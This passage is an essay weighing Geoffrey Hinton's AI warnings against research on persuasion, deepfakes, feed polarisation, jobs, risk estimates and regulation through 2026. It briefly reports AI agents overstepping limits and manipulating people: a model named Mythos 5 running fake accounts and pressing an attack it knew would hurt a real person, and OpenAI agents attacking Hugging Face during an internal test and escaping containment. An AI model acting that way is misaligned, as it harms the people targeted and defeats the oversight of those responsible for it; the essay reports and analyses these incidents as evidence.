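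Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to rely on information. When they told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing, so the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. Perhaps accuracy fell because a model that has to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones.

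In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report newer experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to prepare and to win. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3, and the AI systems by 4.6 points more than the debaters. Eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, did not significantly improve their results.

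A debater typed about 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 almost at once. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers slowed it to human speed and cut its messages to about 51 words. It then tied with the coached debaters.

The AI succeeded by giving people more reasons than a human could type, which is not how a parent gets a toddler to eat vegetables. Still, nobody slows AI down in ordinary use. The AI changed what people did as well as what they said they thought, raising more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

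Both sets of experiments used text and paid their participants. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot. The models also changed views on policy, which is very different from persuading someone to hand over control. In the one attempt described here to manipulate a stranger outside an experiment, Mythos 5's fake accounts failed to persuade the maintainer.

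### Fake news

The fear that "nobody knows what's true anymore" had an early test in 2024, when much of the world voted. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Journalists in Venezuela, for instance, used AI presenters to avoid being identified and punished by the government.

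For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan asked what it would have cost to make something similar without AI. They concluded that it could usually have been made cheaply with an impersonator, a misleading caption or ordinary editing software. They argue that misinformation spreads because people want to believe it, so increasing the supply has less effect than one might expect.

Their count would miss fakes that fooled everyone or circulated in private messages, because *WIRED* could list only what somebody had noticed. It is also a poor measure of how many people saw each fake. The tools for making realistic video have improved a great deal since 2024, so these findings can't establish what happened in the 2026 American midterms. But they are evidence against the idea that voters would quickly become unable to tell what was true once convincing fakes were cheap to make.

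### Feeds that make people indignant

Hinton's worry about polarisation concerned the algorithms that choose what people see online, which are older than chatbots. The evidence on them is mixed. Two studies published in 2023 reported experiments run around the American election of 2020. In one, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, replaced the usual algorithm on Facebook and Instagram with a feed that showed the newest posts first, and found no significant change in polarisation after three months. In the other, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut what about 23,000 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third, and found no measurable difference in their political attitudes.

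Those experiments changed the order or the sources of posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, tested the effect of the hostile content itself. *Science* published it the following year. The 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds on X as they read. A language model identified posts expressing contempt for the other party or for democratic rules, and the extension moved these up for some people and down for others.

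After about a week, people who saw less of this material felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The researchers didn't need cooperation from X, which could otherwise have decided what they were allowed to test.

A two-point change is small, and nobody knows whether it would grow over years or fade as people got used to the new feed. The volunteers had also agreed to let researchers alter what they saw, so they may not be typical. But the experiment supports Hinton's mechanism, because changing the amount of infuriating material moved people's feelings in the expected direction. The Facebook results suggest that switching off the algorithm isn't enough to reverse its effects.

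### Jobs and who gains

AI has not put people out of work on a large scale, at least in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an update of a paper from August 2025, tracks between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month using data from the payroll company ADP. Total employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. Employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development, rose by about 4%.

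Workers aged 22 to 25 have done much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Had the exposed group kept pace, it would stand at 110% of its 2022 level, but it stands at 89%, so the shortfall is

1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines are concentrated in work where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people use it as an aid, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

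It's less clear that AI is the cause. One rival explanation is that higher interest rates discouraged hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reply that rates don't explain why beginners suffered most, and the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the same three economists acknowledge that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's records do. AI probably explains part of the shortfall, but nobody can yet say how much.

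Hinton also feared that the rich would take the gains from AI. The American payroll data show little change in base pay, but they leave out bonuses, shares and company profits. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, comes closer to answering the question. It links surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their earnings. Chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time, and only 3% to 7% of that gain reached the workers as higher pay.

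The study doesn't establish who received the rest. It could have gone to employers as profit, to customers as better service or to workers as an easier day. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. The findings fit Hinton's fear that higher productivity won't automatically raise wages, but they don't show the gains going to the rich.

### Which warnings have the most support

AI agents do take harmful steps to reach goals that people give them, and in 2026 those steps affected real organisations. This is the best-supported of Hinton's warnings, and it is part of the one he cared about most. The evidence for the further claim that agents will seek lasting control is much weaker and comes mostly from staged experiments. Large randomised experiments also support his claim that AI can be very good at persuasion, although no current system can steer adults as a parent steers a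 toddler.

Some evidence supports his warning about jobs for people starting their careers, and there is evidence that AI has a small effect on polarisation. His warning about the collapse of shared truth has the least support. AI has made fakes cheaper to make, but people who wanted to deceive voters in the 2024 elections could mostly have done so without it.

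## His critics, his remedies and his later views, 2023 to 2026

### Whether talk of takeover distracts from present harms

When Bennett told Hinton that other experts thought his fears distracted from misinformation, fraud and discrimination, that criticism was already several weeks old. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter focused on imagined future risks instead of what companies were already doing. They listed the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a huge scale, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

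Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told *Fast Company* in May 2023 that the main danger came from the corporations that controlled AI. She was also disappointed that Hinton hadn't supported Gebru and Mitchell when they raised concerns inside Google. Both had since left the company after bitter disputes. Hinton had told CNN that week that their concerns were less "existentially serious" than machines taking over. Two days before the PBS broadcast, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the field's founders disagreed about both what the dangers were and how to prevent them.

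These critics argued that attention is limited, so worry about takeover leaves less for discrimination or fraud. They also argued that talk of machines seizing control makes the machines seem responsible for harm, when companies chose to build and sell them. Hinton told Bennett that he wanted people to work on both kinds of risk, which addresses only the claim about attention. He added that he had focused on takeover partly because he thought countries could cooperate on it.

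Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which *PNAS* published in 2025. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines describing AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Every group was more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

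This is good evidence against the idea that each new worry pushes out an old one, at least in the minutes after someone reads a headline. But Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, and the critics were also thinking of money and laws. Foundations have fixed budgets, and legislatures have limited time. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than 100 campaign groups and unions complained that its focus on the most advanced models had shut out the workers whom AI already affected. But one law can address both current harms and large-scale risks. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 restricts uses such as social scoring and also sets rules for models that pose large-scale risks. Nobody seems to have measured how often laws address both.

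### The radiologists

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, thinks Hinton is a bad forecaster. In September 2026 the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang replied (Constantin, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, 2026). He also said that the figure had no basis in research and that such predictions do harm, for instance by scaring young people away from college (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026). A month later he told a conference in Berlin that talk of the end of civilisation was "made up" and "cheap" (AFP, *Nvidia boss criticises 'cheap' AI doomsday warnings*, 2026).

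The clearest evidence for Huang's view is a prediction Hinton made in 2016. He told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that neural networks would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists' average income was about 48% higher than in 2015, according to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, they would now be badly short of radiologists.

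Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. A Swedish trial called MASAI partly supports his claim. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or screening in which software sorted the scans by risk and usually sent only the riskiest to two readers. Screening with the software detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 showed no increase in cancers found between screenings, which are the ones a worse system would have missed.

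The software has become very useful for reading scans, but in the trial a radiologist still read every one. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, and hospitals order more scans as reading them gets cheaper. Hinton's mistake was to assume that what a machine could do would determine what happened in the world. He makes a similar assumption when he argues that machines smarter than people would end up in charge, so the radiology forecast is a fair reason to be wary of that argument.

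Huang also has a point about harm. In a 2019 survey by Bo Gong and colleagues, about one in six Canadian medical students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had put them off.

But some of Hinton's predictions have been right. He spent decades insisting that neural networks would work when most of his field thought they wouldn't. In October 2026 he told *The Guardian* that the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves had sounded like fantasy only a few years earlier. "And it's all happened," he said, as Constantin reports. He was referring to the attack on Hugging Face, and he is right about that. Huang himself told Klein that AI companies shouldn't release systems they don't control, advice that would make little sense if the danger were made up.

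Another problem with a forecast of takeover is that nobody can check it in time for it to be useful. Hinton has made one prediction that people can check. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports him warning in November that AI could cause a large-scale incident this year or next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. If no such incident happens by the end of 2027, that would count against him, though it wouldn't quite refute him because he said only that it "could" happen.

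### From 10% to 1%

Hinton replied to Huang that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said that if you were told a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, "you wouldn't get on the bus."

The bus comparison works as an argument about decisions. Nobody would board a bus with a 1% chance of crashing either, so it hardly matters whether the 10% is accurate. But the comparison can't establish whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in a billion, which does matter. It also assumes that the passenger can stay at home. One person or company can refuse to take part, but the others will go ahead, and if Hinton is right about takeover, the people who refused would die too.

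Hinton's own estimate of the risk from AI has mostly stayed between 10% and 20%, but the outcome it describes keeps changing. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a republished Chinese column, traces the estimate to 2023, when he put the chance of catastrophic consequences at about 10%. In December 2024 he gave BBC radio a range of 10% to 20%, which Protothema's *Terrifying warning from the “godfather” of AI* (2024) describes both as the chance of extinction within three decades and as the chance of "catastrophic consequences". In April 2025 he gave CBS the same range for AI systems taking control. Fortune quotes him calling it a "wild guess" and saying that experts could agree only on something above 1% and below 99%. Digital Watch reports that in July 2025 his figure was 20% for catastrophic harm within 20 years. Scribner reports that Klein, in his question to Huang, described the outcome as the collapse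 of society.

These are different events. People could lose control to AI systems and go on living, perhaps comfortably, and a society could collapse without anyone going extinct. The periods matter too. DoNews says that in September 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that the chance of extinction within ten years was above 10%. If the risk stayed at 10% a decade, the chance over 30 years would be

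1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

which is well above what he had said in 2024. The risk needn't be constant, of course. If nearly all of it falls in the next ten years, while people are learning to deal with smarter machines, the total for 30 years could be barely more than 10%.

In October 2026, about a week after the *Guardian* interview with the bus, *El País* published the interview *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI* (Alpañés, 2026). In its headline, Hinton says, "I'm not a doomer," and puts the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%, without giving a time period. That estimate fits poorly with his earlier remarks on *Newsnight*, where, according to DoNews, he called people who say 1% foolish.

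The two figures are compatible if the 1% is for destruction and the 10% to 20% is for takeover. In that case he expects only 5% to 10% of takeovers to end with everyone dead. That would be fairly hopeful, but he has sometimes applied the higher range to extinction. Alternatively, the headline may have omitted the words "more than" from his usual formula. This is a guess, but in November he told Channel 4 News that there was "a significant chance" of AI exterminating mankind, which seems inconsistent with having just cut his estimate by nine-tenths.

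These numbers can't show whether Hinton has become more or less worried, and he himself told CNN in August 2026 that there isn't enough evidence to work out precise probabilities. He has also remarked that people's intuitions about the risk tend to agree with their financial interests. That is a reason to discount the estimate of zero from a man who sells AI chips, but it doesn't support an estimate of 10%.

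### Equal resources

Nobody publishes a reliable figure for how AI companies divide their spending, so it is hard to say how far they are from the equal split that Hinton asked for on PBS. The best measure is a count of research papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety. That figure is several years old and leaves out unpublished work inside companies, but it is close to the 99 to 1 split that Hinton complained of in May 2023.

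He has since asked for less. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science*, he, Bengio and others asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. OpenAI had promised less than that in July 2023, when it set up a team under Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student, to work on controlling superintelligent AI and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024 when its leaders left, and former staff told *Fortune* that it had never received anything close to that share.

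Any such quota would be hard to enforce, because the same work often serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. A company could meet a target of one third largely by relabelling existing work.

### An AI that cares about people

Hinton has also become more specific about what the money should pay for. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises a September 2026 interview with *The Atlantic* in which he imagined an AI system with the job of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method was to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide because they wanted a better world to live in.

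More intelligence helps here only if the system cares what people meant. Hinton told *The Atlantic* that current systems don't. "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them," he said. The replays of Mythos 5's attack support him, since the model went ahead after acknowledging that the attack would hurt a real person.

At the Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he suggested building something like a mother's instinct into AI, because a mother and her baby were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. On PBS he had used a parent and a two-year-old to show how easily AI could manipulate people. Both examples describe the same relationship, which is good or frightening depending on whether the parent has the child's interests at heart. Evolution gave mothers that concern over millions of years, but Hinton admitted that he didn't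 know how to produce it in a machine. His remedy is therefore a research goal, and the shortfall is the same unsolved problem he described to Rothman in 2023.

### Cooperation like that over nuclear war

At the end of May 2023, a few weeks after telling Bennett that he expected countries to cooperate to prevent an AI takeover, Hinton signed the *Statement on AI Risk*. This single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, puts the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and several Chinese scientists also signed the statement, which did not commit its signatories to any action.

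He, Bengio and about 400 other scientists asked for more in a letter they signed on 13 October 2026. According to Constantin, they called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record containment failures. Governments want AI that can hack for their own spies and armed forces, so their interests are less alike here than in Hinton's example of takeover. But no government gains from an agent that escapes and attacks whatever it finds, and governments would give up little by sharing a record of escapes.

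Talks between the United States and China on AI have produced less than the announcements suggest. The two governments share a general principle, but outsiders cannot tell what either has promised to do. After a summit in September 2026, the American side announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and the Chinese account said that AI should remain under human control. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

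The nuclear precedent went much further. Under a 1987 treaty, the Americans and the Soviets destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. Inspectors could probably count large data centres as they counted missiles, but a model's weights fit on a few disks, and it's much harder to establish what somebody is training a model to do. The treaty also came more than 40 years after Hiroshima, whereas in October 2026 Hinton thought people had "a couple of years" to adapt.

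### Stopping, steering and slowing down

On PBS, Hinton had opposed stopping AI development, mainly because of its uses in medicine. He hadn't signed the letter asking for a six-month pause. Later in 2023 he also thought stopping was impossible, and the full title of WNYC Studios' radio programme *Geoffrey Hinton* includes his words "far too late".

In October 2025, however, he signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. On 16 September 2026 he addressed a private briefing for US senators. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. No AI company was on the programme. Afterwards Hinton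 told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act.

Hinton told *The Atlantic* that the idea the senators liked best was to treat AI like medicines, which companies can't sell until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved them. Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, and independent evaluators would check. He compared regulation to a car's steering wheel and said it shouldn't work like the brakes. In a podcast of 6 October, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he repeated that AI won't stop and shouldn't. He also described giving GPT an algorithm he had thought of 30 years earlier and getting back, within minutes, experiments that would once have taken him a week.

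By November he sounded gloomier. He told *The Guardian* that people might have been better off never developing AI, a remark TechRadar quoted in its headline, *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing’*. Siobhan Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, places him firmly among those who want to slow AI down. He told her he wasn't convinced by Anthropic's argument for continuing to develop AI in case China gets there first.

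Most of this is consistent. The screening software in the Swedish trial only looks for tumours in X-rays, so a ban on superintelligence wouldn't affect it. A person can also regret that a technology exists and still think it would be wrong to give up its benefits now. The conflict is between steering and slowing down, because some medical advances come from the same general models that worry Hinton. Ma notes that Anthropic's Claude had just helped to discover an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Slowing those models down would delay such discoveries, and some patients would die waiting. Hinton may well think slowing down is worth that harm, but the steering-wheel metaphor obscures it.

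Hinton's comparison with medicines also leaves a gap, because a rule requiring approval before release wouldn't cover internal tests. Such a rule wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that included an unreleased model. The FDA's rules are stricter than Hinton's summary of them, since a company must also clear a new drug with the agency before trying it on people. An AI law that copied this would cover dangerous tests as well as products, and would slow AI development.

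Congress has passed neither version. On the day of the briefing, Senator John Kennedy was trying to pass a bill requiring companies to have a "kill switch" for their AI. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything broader "would be impossible" before the November elections and probably until the new Congress met in January. Senator Adam Schiff has since proposed a law requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to what Hinton asked for. In early December the news site Transformer listed it among three major proposals, none of which had become law.
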